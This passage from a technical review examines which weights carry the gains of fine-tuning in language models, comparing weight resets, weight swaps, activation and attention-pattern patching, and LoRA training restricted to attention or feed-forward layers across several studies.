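These swaps all choose a meaningful part of the model, but Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HFT* (half fine-tuning), chose half of the matrices more or less at random. Starting from Llama-2-chat 7B, they restored half of the weights in its layers to their base-model values. In every layer, they reset two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random. They reset two of the three feed-forward matrices in half of the layers and one in the rest. The embedding and output head kept their chat-model values.

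The reset model recovered much of the factual knowledge that the chat model had apparently lost, and its general abilities declined only slightly. Hui and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 themselves on Tülu V2, a broad collection of instructions, and repeated the reset. A HumanEval problem counts as solved here if any of ten attempts passes, and the knowledge score is the average of three question-answering tests.

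| Model and test | Base | After SFT | Half reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of six ability tests | 34.4 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 12.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 26.2 | 36.9 | 32.5 |
| 7B, knowledge | 22.9 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| 13B, average of six ability tests | 45.0 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| 13B, GSM8K | 34.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| 13B, HumanEval | 32.7 | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| 13B, knowledge | 15.7 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

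The 7-billion-parameter model keeps about nine-tenths of its average gain after half of the changes are reset. It keeps 85% of its GSM8K gain and 59% of its HumanEval gain. The larger model keeps 90% of its HumanEval gain and does slightly better on GSM8K than before the reset. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. On a sample of that size, the SFT and reset models differ by two questions at one model size and four at the other.

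Resetting half of the changes also recovers less than a fifth of the lost knowledge score at both model sizes. Some of the drop may reflect a change in answer style rather than forgetting, because these tests require an exact match and a model trained to answer in full sentences would do badly on them.

These hybrids also split up the attention matrices in every layer, leaving, for example, a new output projection beside an old value matrix. The reset models still worked, so such a split does not always do serious damage. Splitting the v–o pair therefore seems to explain less of why Shao and Wu's hybrids with new q, k and v weights solved no AIME problems. Their donor had trained on long reasoning solutions and may have changed in ways that make such splits more damaging.

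Hui's team found the reset's benefits inconsistent and blamed the random choice of matrices. They instead froze a random half before training, so that the other half could adjust. This raised the average ability score to 42.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.1 for the 13-billion one, above both full fine-tuning and the reset. Freezing half of the weights also beat ordinary training on a sequence of eight tasks, whether they selected matrices within each layer, whole layers, or weights across the whole model. The choice affected the size of the benefit, but the model could learn the tasks with many different halves frozen.

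### Undoing up to 90%

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer factual questions without reference material. They then reset the parameters that had changed most to their values from before fine-tuning. Undoing up to 90% of the updates did no harm, and in some cases it raised accuracy by more than 10%.

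Fine-tuning had taught the models few facts here. Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the pretrained model could already complete the relevant statement. After fine-tuning on 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B correctly answered at most 1.8% of the questions in the group it had never completed before, whichever group the training examples came from. It correctly answered between 83% and 93% of the questions in the group it had completed most often. Fine-tuning mainly trained the model to output facts it had already learned in pretraining, and keeping a small part of the weight changes may be enough for that.

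More training often lowered accuracy. The models did best after only 240 examples, and their accuracy was as much as 14% lower after 1,920. Training on facts the model didn't know was the most damaging. Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5% after 1,920 examples of these facts, compared with 57.5% after as many examples of facts it half knew. As with TAIA, an improvement after restoring old weights may come from undoing this damage.

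How much fine-tuning a model can lose and still keep the benefit thus varies widely. Ye's team could undo 90%, starting with the largest changes. Hui's team could undo half and keep most of the gain. Bandarkar's math expert models needed at least 70 to 80% of their updates, even when the researchers discarded the smallest changes first. The difference probably depends largely on how much the model had to learn.

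### What this implies for an attention hybrid

A hybrid that takes only the attention weights from the SFT model resets the other weights to their values before fine-tuning. In Qwen-7B, these are about two-thirds of the weights in the layers. If many different subsets of the fine-tuned weights are enough to produce most of a gain, a hybrid can keep most of it even when the gain is not specific to the weights that were swapped in. Jiang's summarisation hybrids kept four-fifths of the improvement with new attention weights and old feed-forward layers, but Hui's 7-billion-parameter model kept nine-tenths of its average gain with a random half of its fine-tuned matrices. Without a random subset of the same size for comparison, it is hard to attribute Jiang's result to attention in particular.

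Redundancy can't explain every result. Under Xu's sequential recipe, the new attention weights alone produced two-thirds of the GSM8K gain, while the much larger non-attention group produced almost none. If the useful changes were spread evenly and any large subset were enough, the larger group should have done at least as well. The difference between the two groups is better evidence that attention has a special role than the size of the attention hybrid's gain is.

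MoI's hybrids fit this pattern less easily, because even the hybrid with the larger group of new weights had none of the GSM8K gain. Resetting a random half of the MoI model's matrices would help explain why. If that hybrid also lost the whole gain, MoI's changes would be unusually interdependent throughout the model. If it kept most of the gain, as Hui's models did, the loss would come from separating the attention weights from the rest.

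## Exchanging activations compared with exchanging weights

The block swaps after consistency training suggested that the parts that training changed can differ from the parts that carry the new behaviour while the model runs. Researchers often study a running model with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and leaves every weight unchanged. In its standard form, the replacement output comes from the same model reading a different prompt. To compare two models, researchers give both the same prompt and copy a component's output from the fine-tuned model's run into the chat model's run.

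### An unchanged head that passes on a change

Suppose a prompt begins with an instruction to answer in capitals. An early feed-forward layer marks this by writing a number $s$ into the residual stream at the instruction's tokens. A later attention head copies $0.8s$ to the last token, where this value determines how strongly the model favours capitals. In the chat model, $s = 1$. Fine-tuning changes the early layer so that $s = 5$, but does not change the head.

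| What the chat model receives from the fine-tuned model | $s$ | Signal at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.8 |
| the head's output | 1 | 4 |
| the head's weights | 1 | 0.8 |
| the early layer's weights | 5 | 4 |

Replacing the head's output reproduces the whole effect of fine-tuning, but swapping its weights does nothing, because fine-tuning didn't change them. Patching the early layer's output at the instruction's tokens would also reproduce the effect, so activation patching identifies both the source of the change and the head that relays it, without distinguishing between them. A researcher who patches only at the last token would find just the head.

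More generally, a component's output $h(W, u)$ depends on its weights $W$ and its input $u$. The difference between the fine-tuned model (subscript $s$) and the chat model (subscript $c$) splits into two parts:

$$h(W_s,u_s) - h(W_c,u_c) = \underbrace{h(W_s,u_c) - h(W_c,u_c)}_{\text{own new weights}} + \underbrace{h(W_s,u_s) - h(W_s,u_c)}_{\text{changed input}}$$

Activation patching transfers the combined effect of a component's new weights and its changed input. Swapping the component's weights into the chat model transfers only the effect of the new weights, because the component's input still comes from the chat model's earlier layers. For the head in the example, the new weights contribute 0 and the changed input accounts for all 3.2.

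Weight swaps can also miss relevant changes. If a behaviour needs both a new early layer and a new head, inserting only one of them doesn't produce the behaviour, as with MoI's hybrids on GSM8K.

Activation patching is also inherently biased toward attention. Only attention moves information between tokens, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect the last token only through attention heads. Patching at the last token will therefore find important heads in any model that follows instructions, no matter which weights training changed.

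### Where the claim about attention came from

The claim that instruction tuning acts through attention goes back to *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which Jiang and colleagues cite in support of TAIA. The study compared LLaMA 7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned for conversation, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct, without exchanging weights or activations.

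To describe what an attention head responds to, Wu and colleagues listed the 100 words whose embeddings most activate each dimension of its query and key matrices. They paired query words with related key words and described the head by the pairs that recurred most often. They then took 45 verbs that are common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and a control set of 3,000 frequent verbs. Among the heads where a verb's number of pairs had changed, they calculated the percentage where it had increased, with 50% meaning no trend.

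| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, frequent verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, frequent verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| 9–16 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| 17–24 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 53.0 |
| 25–32 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 57.0 | 52.1 |

The difference between the two sets of verbs is statistically significant only in the first eight layers (p = 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral), and only LLaMA's remains significant after correcting for eight comparisons. The method also treats every head as if its input were raw word embeddings, which is reasonable in the first layers but less so in later ones, where the residual stream includes the output of many other layers. Because the method leaves out the value and output matrices, it can't show whether fine-tuning changed what the heads copy.

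Wu and colleagues also found changes in the feed-forward layers. They extracted the 300 main directions of each layer's output matrix, listed the 15 words closest to each, and had ChatGPT describe the concept and name the tasks it could serve. After fine-tuning, the share of concepts suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share suited to coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. The share suited to translation fell by about a percentage point, and the share suited to mathematics hardly changed. These shifts are small, but the study does not show that the attention changes mattered more, because counts of word pairs cannot be directly compared with counts of labelled concepts.

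Their third finding is that Vicuna's answers depend more consistently on the instruction words in the prompt than LLaMA's do. They measured this with gradients that run through the whole model, so changes in any component, not just attention, could have produced the difference.

### Weight Patching, step by step

Sun and colleagues directly tested which changed weights help a model follow instructions. They mainly used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether an answer follows the instruction. They asked the model to answer in capitals, avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, highlight sections or put the answer in quotation marks.

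The method needs a score for every attention head and every feed-forward neuron (one of the thousands of entries in a feed-forward layer's expanded vector). Checking full answers for each of them would be slow and often uninformative, since a single neuron rarely changes whether an answer passes. So the researchers built an internal measure. They ran the instruction-tuned model on the same prompts with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one chosen position:

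$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ z(x_i^{\text{with}}) - z(x_i^{\text{without}}) \big]$$

Here $z$ is the residual stream's state at a given layer, $v$ is the instruction direction, and $F(M, x)$ measures how similar model $M$'s state on prompt $x$ is to $v$. The layer was chosen by adding each layer's direction to the base model as it ran and keeping the one that best made the model obey. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the network. The defaults are layer 17 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 of 32 in the 8-billion one, and 27 of 40 in the 13-billion one.

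The next step, the transplant, copied a neuron's column of the gate matrix, its column of the up matrix and its row of the down matrix, which together determine when the neuron is active and what it outputs. For an attention head, it copied only the head's slices of the query and output matrices. In many recent models several heads share the same keys and values, so copying those would alter the other heads too. The test therefore misses any instruction-following change in the key and value matrices. Llama-2-13B doesn't share keys and values between heads, so a test on that model could copy the slices of all four matrices.

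The score for a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its new weights close, averaged over prompts:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)} \right]$$

A neuron scores 10% if transplanting it raises the base model's similarity from 0.10 to 0.15 and the tuned model's similarity is 0.60.

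The 3-billion-parameter model has 672 heads but more than 229,000 neurons. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours on three consumer graphics cards, and the 13-billion-parameter model took 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore approximated the numerator with derivatives, which a program can compute for all the weights at once:

$$F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

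The sum runs over the weights $p$ in the component, and $\Delta\theta_p$ is how much training changed each one. The approximation takes less than half a minute to compute, even for the largest model. For heads, about two-thirds of the exact top 20 also appear in the approximate top 20 at every model size. For neurons, the two top-1,000 lists overlap by 80% in the smallest model but by only 53% and 49% in the larger two. These overlaps are far above the less than 1% expected by chance, but the neuron rankings in the larger models are still rough. The researchers ran the exact test on neurons in only a limited number of cases.

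Both versions measure the effect of inserting a change into the base model, so a change that has an effect only in combination with other new weights scores near zero. The approximation corresponds to the direct effects in the earlier expansion for MoI and omits the interaction term.

### Early neurons and later heads

For comparison, Sun and colleagues ran activation patching between the same models, with the same prompts and measure. The two methods' lists of top components overlap little. On the capitals task, activation patching ranks heads in the middle layers and neurons near them highly, while the weight scores are highest for neurons in early layers. The pattern is the same in the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models, where activation patching ranks components in the middle and later layers highly.

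This is the result to expect from the example with the unchanged head, and two further experiments fit it. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranks highest ruins the tuned model's use of capitals, but putting the tuned versions of those heads into the base model restores little of the behaviour. Disabling the early neurons does more damage, and transplanting them restores much more. A different set of neurons matters after the layer where the researchers take their measurement. These neurons seem to turn the signal to use capitals into capital letters, and transplanting them also restores a large part of the behaviour.

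For each of the top 20 heads, Sun and colleagues also listed the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes most increase what the head needs. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the list from Weight Patching, depending on the model, and for the best-matching head the figure was 54% to 57%. They take this as evidence that the early neurons supply the heads. But some of the overlap is unavoidable, because both scores multiply the same weight changes by derivatives of the same measure, and the derivative for an early neuron already includes its effect through each later head.

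Within the neurons, the gate and up matrices matter more than the down matrix. If feed-forward layers work like lookup tables, as Geva and colleagues describe them, fine-tuning would mainly have changed which inputs activate an entry, and to a lesser extent what the entry outputs. This doesn't fit well with the idea that feed-forward changes add stored knowledge while attention changes handle instructions.

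The comparison between heads and neurons is uneven. The restoration tests transplant up to the top 5% of each, but in the 3-billion-parameter model, 5% of the neurons hold about 106 million weights, four times as many as the query and output slices of 5% of the heads. The tests also leave out the heads' key and value weights. Comparing complete heads with an equal number of neuron weights might narrow the difference, though the difference would have to narrow a lot for attention to be the main source.

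Wu's word pairs and the neuron scores both point to early layers, but to different components of those layers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an early head could have gained connections to instruction verbs that contribute little to the final answer, or the change could be in the head's keys, which Weight Patching doesn't move.

### Similarity to one direction

All the rankings depend on the instruction direction, so they are useful only if moving towards it means following the instruction. The best evidence for this is that adding the direction to the base model makes it follow the instructions, with accuracy on the six tasks close to the tuned model's and in a few cases slightly higher. Sun and colleagues also repeated the capitals analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with an output-based measure (the difference between the model's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's) and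 found nearly the same top components.

But the method worked only for these six tasks, which all concern formatting or punctuation. On the rest of IFEval, the directions were too weak to use. A request to explain something to a child, or to satisfy three conditions at once, may not correspond to a single direction. The direction also comes from the tuned model, so components score higher when they make the base model resemble the tuned model internally. A transplant that produced the right behaviour through a different internal mechanism would score low.

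For this reason, the behavioural tests are stronger evidence than the similarity scores. Transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models recovered a substantial part of the accuracy on the IFEval tasks, and components chosen by their weights did consistently better than those chosen by activation patching. In one example, the base model began to answer entirely in capitals after receiving the transplanted neurons. Neurons chosen for one task usually helped that task most, but they also helped others to some extent. These hybrids were tested on explicit requests that a program could check, unlike those of Jiang, Shao and Yoon.

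The researchers then used the scores to merge three models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B for instructions, mathematics and code. Ordinary averaging gives each model an equal share of every weight. Their method sets each model's share of a head or neuron in proportion to its score there, counting negative scores as zero. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Models merged | Plain averaging | Best other method | Weight Patching scores |
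|---|---|---|---|
| code, instructions | 34.1 | 34.5 | 37.8 |
| code, mathematics | 29.8 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| instructions, mathematics | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| all three | 33.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 |

The merged models' whole advantage comes from IFEval. On the other five benchmarks, which cover code, mathematics and general knowledge, they average 0.3 to 1.2 points below the best other method in all four cases. The scores seem to help preserve instruction following but to offer no particular advantage for code or mathematics.

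Even the IFEval result is hard to interpret as preserved instruction-following ability. The merger of the code and instruction models scores 54.0%, but the instruction model alone scores only 35.5% and plain averaging scores 40.3%, so something about mixing the models raises the score. Shuffling the component scores before merging would show how much it matters which component gets which score.

### Exchanging attention patterns

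In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study when models learn to follow the misleading cues from their consistency-training work. They found a real counterpart to the unchanged head. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had switched. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%, so the first eight carry the cue. The researchers then restored the base model's query and output weights in the main heads of the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B, which its developers trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base. The model still chose the suggested wrong answer on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before, so whatever training had changed wasn't mainly in those weights.

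To check that copied weights can affect this behaviour at all, Gupta and colleagues copied early layers from the SFT model into the base model and tested it in chat format. Copying the feed-forward parts of the first two layers alone raised the share of suggested answers from 21% to 57%, and copying the first 12 layers in full raised it to 90%. Accuracy without the cue also rose, from 3% to 22% and 72% respectively. Part of the effect is therefore that the base model became able to answer questions in chat format, which it must do before a cue can mislead it. Still, Weight Patching also points to early feed-forward layers, though its test had a different purpose.

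The attention-pattern swap concerns a later stage of training. Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B were both trained with preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL stage made both models more responsive to cues. When the cue was a mildly worded suggestion, the probability it added to the wrong answer grew by about 7.5 percentage points in each model.

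To see whether a change in attention explains this, the researchers ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded the attention weights $a_{ij}$ after the softmax. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's $a_{ij}$ in six layers, keeping its own values, output projections and everything outside those layers. If $S$ is the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer, the result is the fraction of the distance to the donor that the swap covers:

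$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

The six layers (10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo) are just below the "reader" heads, which usually attend most strongly to the letter of the suggested answer. "Writer" heads also affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the RL checkpoint with DPO patterns and the second is for the DPO checkpoint with RL patterns.

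| Layers with the donor's patterns | Tulu | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| layer 17, with Tulu's main writer head | 0.68, 0.64 | not applicable |
| six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | not applicable |
| the three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |

The results for the middle layers come from 57 questions in Tulu and 54 in OLMo, and every confidence interval excludes zero. The swap left correct answers unchanged on questions without a cue, so it didn't simply disrupt the model. On two other types of cue, the swap covered 0.48 to 0.78 of the distance between the checkpoints in the three cases where they measurably differed.

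Swapping patterns in arbitrary layers might have a similar effect, so Gupta and colleagues required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that avoided them and the reader layers. OLMo met this requirement, but Tulu did not. Two of Tulu's random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, and moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did.

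The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, this time excluding layer 17 in Tulu. Every set moved less than 0.3 in both directions, which rules out the possibility that swapping any six layers would produce the effect. The original prediction still counts as failed, because the researchers decided to exclude layer 17 based on results from the same questions. In Tulu, the difference passes through at least two places, the middle layers and layer 17. Their effects overlap, since each moves about 0.7 alone but they move only 0.88 together.

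An attention pattern is also an activation, shaped partly by earlier attention and non-attention layers. Replacing only the queries with the donor's moves 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu. But a query is the product of a weight matrix and an input, so RL may have changed the query matrices in the middle layers or the earlier layers that feed them. Copying the middle layers' query and key matrices from one checkpoint to the other would help distinguish these possibilities. The study's weight copies don't distinguish them, because they compare base models with tuned ones and don't isolate the RL stage.

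The same technique could test Xu's explanation of the MoI hybrids. When MoI's attention weights are placed in Qwen-7B-chat, they compute their patterns from the outputs of the old layers, so the hybrid may never attend to the text as the MoI model does. A researcher could run both models on the same text and replace the hybrid's attention patterns with the MoI model's at every new token. If the hybrid's GSM8K score then rose well above 47.4%, this would show that the old feed-forward layers could use the new attention and that the hybrid had lacked the right queries and keys. If the score did not change, the new patterns would not be enough without other changes, in the values or in the feed-forward layers.

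## Training only one kind of component

A researcher can also freeze most of the model before fine-tuning, train only one kind of component, and measure how much of the usual gain appears. The trained component adapts to the frozen weights around it, which avoids the mismatch that can spoil a hybrid model. However, this method shows where a model *can* learn a skill, while swapping tests where unrestricted fine-tuning made its changes.

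In the earlier notation, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts $A$ and $N$ together to lower the training loss $L$, and ends at $(A_s, N_s)$. Attention-only training keeps the old non-attention weights $N_c$ and looks for the attention weights that work best with them:

$$A^{*} = \arg\min_{A} L(A, N_c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad L(A^{*}, N_c) \le L(A_s, N_c)$$

The inequality holds because $A_s$ is one of the candidates. If a hybrid with new attention works, the old non-attention weights can support the skill, but they might still support it with different attention weights if the hybrid fails. For example, MoI's attention hybrid does no better than Qwen-7B-chat on GSM8K, but attention-only training on the same data might have raised the score a lot. In practice, the order can reverse because training stops short of the lowest loss and benchmarks don't measure training loss. Jiang's TAIA hybrids, for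 example, outscored models in which only attention was trained.

Attention-only and feed-forward-only training can both succeed on the same task without contradiction, since each run may find its own solution. The frozen parts also still strongly affect the model's predictions. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) trained corrections only to the q, k and v matrices, then intervened separately on the output of each layer's attention and feed-forward steps and measured how far the predictions shifted. The feed-forward steps, whose weights had not changed, accounted for 58.4% of the effect. This share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% across four datasets that included Chinese text, code and dialogue. Because it varied so little, it may reflect how transformers usually divide computation between the two steps more than anything the training taught.

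### Reasoning with most of the model frozen

Shao and Wu turned to training with some modules frozen when transplanting output projections stopped helping in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five passes through s1K, a set of 1,000 long worked solutions, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Parts trained | Trainable weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
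|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| embedding and output head | 1.5 billion | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| the same, plus o | 3.2 billion | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| the same, plus q, k, v and o | 5.6 billion | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| everything | 32.8 billion | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

Training the output projections along with the embedding and head matches full training on AIME, with both models solving 11 of 30 problems, but a five-problem difference between two models on this test can easily be chance. MATH-500 is a better mathematics test, and on it the output-projection run keeps about three-quarters of the full gain. On GPQA Diamond, where the result is more precise than on AIME, the run keeps only a third of the gain, 3.5 points out of 10.6. The 7-point gap between this run and full training is borderline statistically significant, but the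 14-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with 3.6 points out of 8.1.

Every run in the table also trained the normalisation scales, the embedding and the output head. Shao and Wu report that fine-tuning failed to converge when they froze the embedding and head. Training those parts without any attention or feed-forward matrices lowered the MATH-500 score by 8 points. Adding the output projections raised it by 13.4 points, more than half of which made up for that loss.

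Shao and Wu's results show that training q, k and v adds little once the output projection (o) is being trained, and that the model can learn a good deal of mathematical reasoning without changing its feed-forward layers. They conclude that the output projection is the only module behind reasoning, or at least the most important one. Their comparison can't establish this, because it has no run that trained the feed-forward layers with attention frozen, and none that trained q, k and v without o. If training only the feed-forward layers worked equally well, there would be no reason to prefer the output projection.

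They also point to the training loss, which fell in a way that suggests overfitting when everything was trained, and more smoothly when only the output projections were added. They take this as a sign that the smaller run learned to reason instead of memorising. But the fully trained model scored at least as high on all three tests, at both model sizes, so any memorisation did not visibly lower its scores.

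### Feed-forward layers alone

Most of the other studies use LoRA, which trains a small correction to each matrix it adapts. Researchers choose which matrices to adapt and, by setting the rank $r$, how much capacity to give them. The correction to a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs has only $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers.

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach models mathematical theorems. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on problems and solutions teaches surface patterns, such as applying the Pythagorean theorem whenever the words "right angle" appear. They extracted theorems from the training problems and wrote out each one's conditions, the role of each variable, examples, and a case where it doesn't apply. They then trained either all the matrices in the layers or only the feed-forward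 ones. GeoQA, in the lower half of the table, consists of geometry questions with diagrams, although the training used only text.

| Model and test | Start | Ordinary SFT | Theorems, all matrices | Theorems, feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
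| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GeoQA | 36.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GeoQA | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GeoQA | 23.2 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

Training the feed-forward layers alone keeps between 54% and 93% of the MATH-500 gain, and on GeoQA it does better than training everything. The MATH-500 differences between the two approaches are at most 2.2 points, which is within sampling error. Attention training therefore wasn't necessary for most of these gains. Peng and colleagues go further and call the feed-forward layers the model's "rule library", but they have no attention-only run. Shao and Wu's study has the opposite gap. Each team showed that one group of weights was enough for much of a gain and concluded that the skill belongs there, without testing the other group alone.

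### A comparison with equal numbers of trainable weights

In *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3's instruction data with LoRA on attention only, on the feed-forward layers only, or on both, and tried a range of learning rates for each. Attention-only training did clearly worse than feed-forward-only training, and training both did no better than training the feed-forward layers alone.

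To offset the larger size of the feed-forward layers, Thinking Machines gave attention a rank of 256 and the feed-forward layers a rank of 128, so each had a similar number of trainable weights (about 0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Training only attention still did worse than training only the feed-forward layers. The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and of training on a small set of worked reasoning examples.

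These supervised runs measured log loss, which depends on how well a model predicts every token of an answer, not just on whether the answer is right. But training only attention also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH problems, where only correct answers earned a reward. A shortage of trainable weights is unlikely to explain this, because in other reinforcement learning runs a rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million weights across all the matrices, matched full training.

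The company suggests a possible reason that doesn't depend on what each component stores. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log probability of token $i$ with respect to the weights. Early in fine-tuning, a training step on token $i$ changes the prediction of token $j$ roughly in proportion to

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j = g_i^{A} \cdot g_j^{A} + g_i^{N} \cdot g_j^{N}$$

Attention-only training keeps only the $A$ term. The larger group of weights usually contributes more to the sum, so dropping the feed-forward part changes the course of learning more than dropping attention does. Raising the LoRA rank on attention can't bring the missing term back, which would explain why equal numbers of trainable weights didn't produce equal results. If this is right, feed-forward layers may learn faster mainly because they are bigger. (A higher learning rate could make up for a sum that was merely smaller,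 so the attention term must also differ in which tokens it helps.)

Training the feed-forward layers also works better than training attention for memorising documents. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), attention-only LoRA consistently stored documents' contents worst, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 below feed-forward-only LoRA on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answers. Without the document in the prompt, feed-forward-only training scored about the same as training everything, with 0.207 against 0.208 on questions about stories and 0.231 against 0.221 on questions about medical records.

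The advantage disappears in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026), which compares placements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven tests. Attention-only training averages 60.2 and feed-forward-only training 60.1. Attention-only training scores slightly higher on GSM8K (85.5% against 84.4%) and on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests (59.8% against 57.9%, a difference of three problems). Both score 47.4% on MATH-500.

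The same study found that a single LoRA correction on the down matrix of layer 1 averaged 63.0, more than either group. The correction could have gone on any of 224 matrices, and its position mattered, since one on the output projection of layer 11 averaged only 55.8. A small change in an early matrix can alter what every later layer receives, and the frozen layers carry out the rest of the computation, so the high score does not show that mathematics, code and general knowledge all reside in that matrix.

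### Learning and forgetting in image models

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained whole groups of weights directly, without LoRA. Their main model, LLaVA-OneVision, feeds encoded images into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model. They taught it five tasks in succession: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images, and telling the time. They also measured its performance on eight benchmarks not used in training. The table gives results in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

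| Part of the language model trained | Gain on the task being taught | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| attention and feed-forward | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| q, k, v and o | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| q, k and v | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| gate, up and down | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| gate and up | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training only the attention weights produced about four-fifths of the gain from training the whole language model, and training only the feed-forward layers produced nearly all of it. These shares add up to well over 100%, so either group could learn much of the same material. When Zhu and colleagues taught each task separately, attention did worst relative to the feed-forward layers on the medical questions, gaining 14.4 points to their 26.5. On counting, the gains were 15.2 and 17.8. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers are better at acquiring new facts, though they also had a clear lead on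 the clock task, which requires hardly any new facts.

The run that trained only q, k and v helps fill a gap in Shao and Wu's experiment. Freezing the output projection lowered the attention-only score by 10 points, so it seems important to train for these tasks too. But the output projection holds about 44% of the attention weights in this model, and Zhu's team didn't freeze an equally large share of the other attention weights for comparison. Attention-only training worked here with the embedding, output head and normalisation scales frozen, so whatever kept Shao and Wu's training from converging isn't a general obstacle to training attention alone.

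Training the feed-forward layers did far more damage to other abilities, and much of that damage seems to come from the form of the answers. After learning to count, the feed-forward-trained model described one picture as "There are 2 photos in the photo." Across training steps and methods, the probability of number words in ordinary captions rose closely with the drop in scores on other benchmarks (rank correlation 0.84). The drop was also partly reversible. When the whole model was trained, its average on the other benchmarks fell from 0.76 to 0.63 after counting, then recovered to 0.74 after the medical questions, which have more varied answers. Those questions were about pathology images, so the model can't have lost all that knowledge and relearned it from them.

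Zhu's team attributes the damage to the down matrix, which writes the feed-forward output into the residual stream. Freezing this matrix prevented most of the damage while keeping nearly all of the learning. It worked less well in LLaVA-NeXT, an 8-billion-parameter model, where it reduced the learning gain from 34.9 to 28.0 points and still left a loss of 8.7 points on other tasks. Even so, these results make it more plausible that TAIA helped by undoing a change in answer style.

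### Models with only a little attention

The strongest claim for attention comes from *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which studied two small models that use attention sparingly. Both have hybrid architectures, which combine attention with recurrent components that carry a running summary from token to token instead of looking back at each earlier one. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs attention and a recurrent component side by side in each of its 36 blocks. The researchers trained both models on 2,000 GSM8K problems, always with a LoRA rank of 16.

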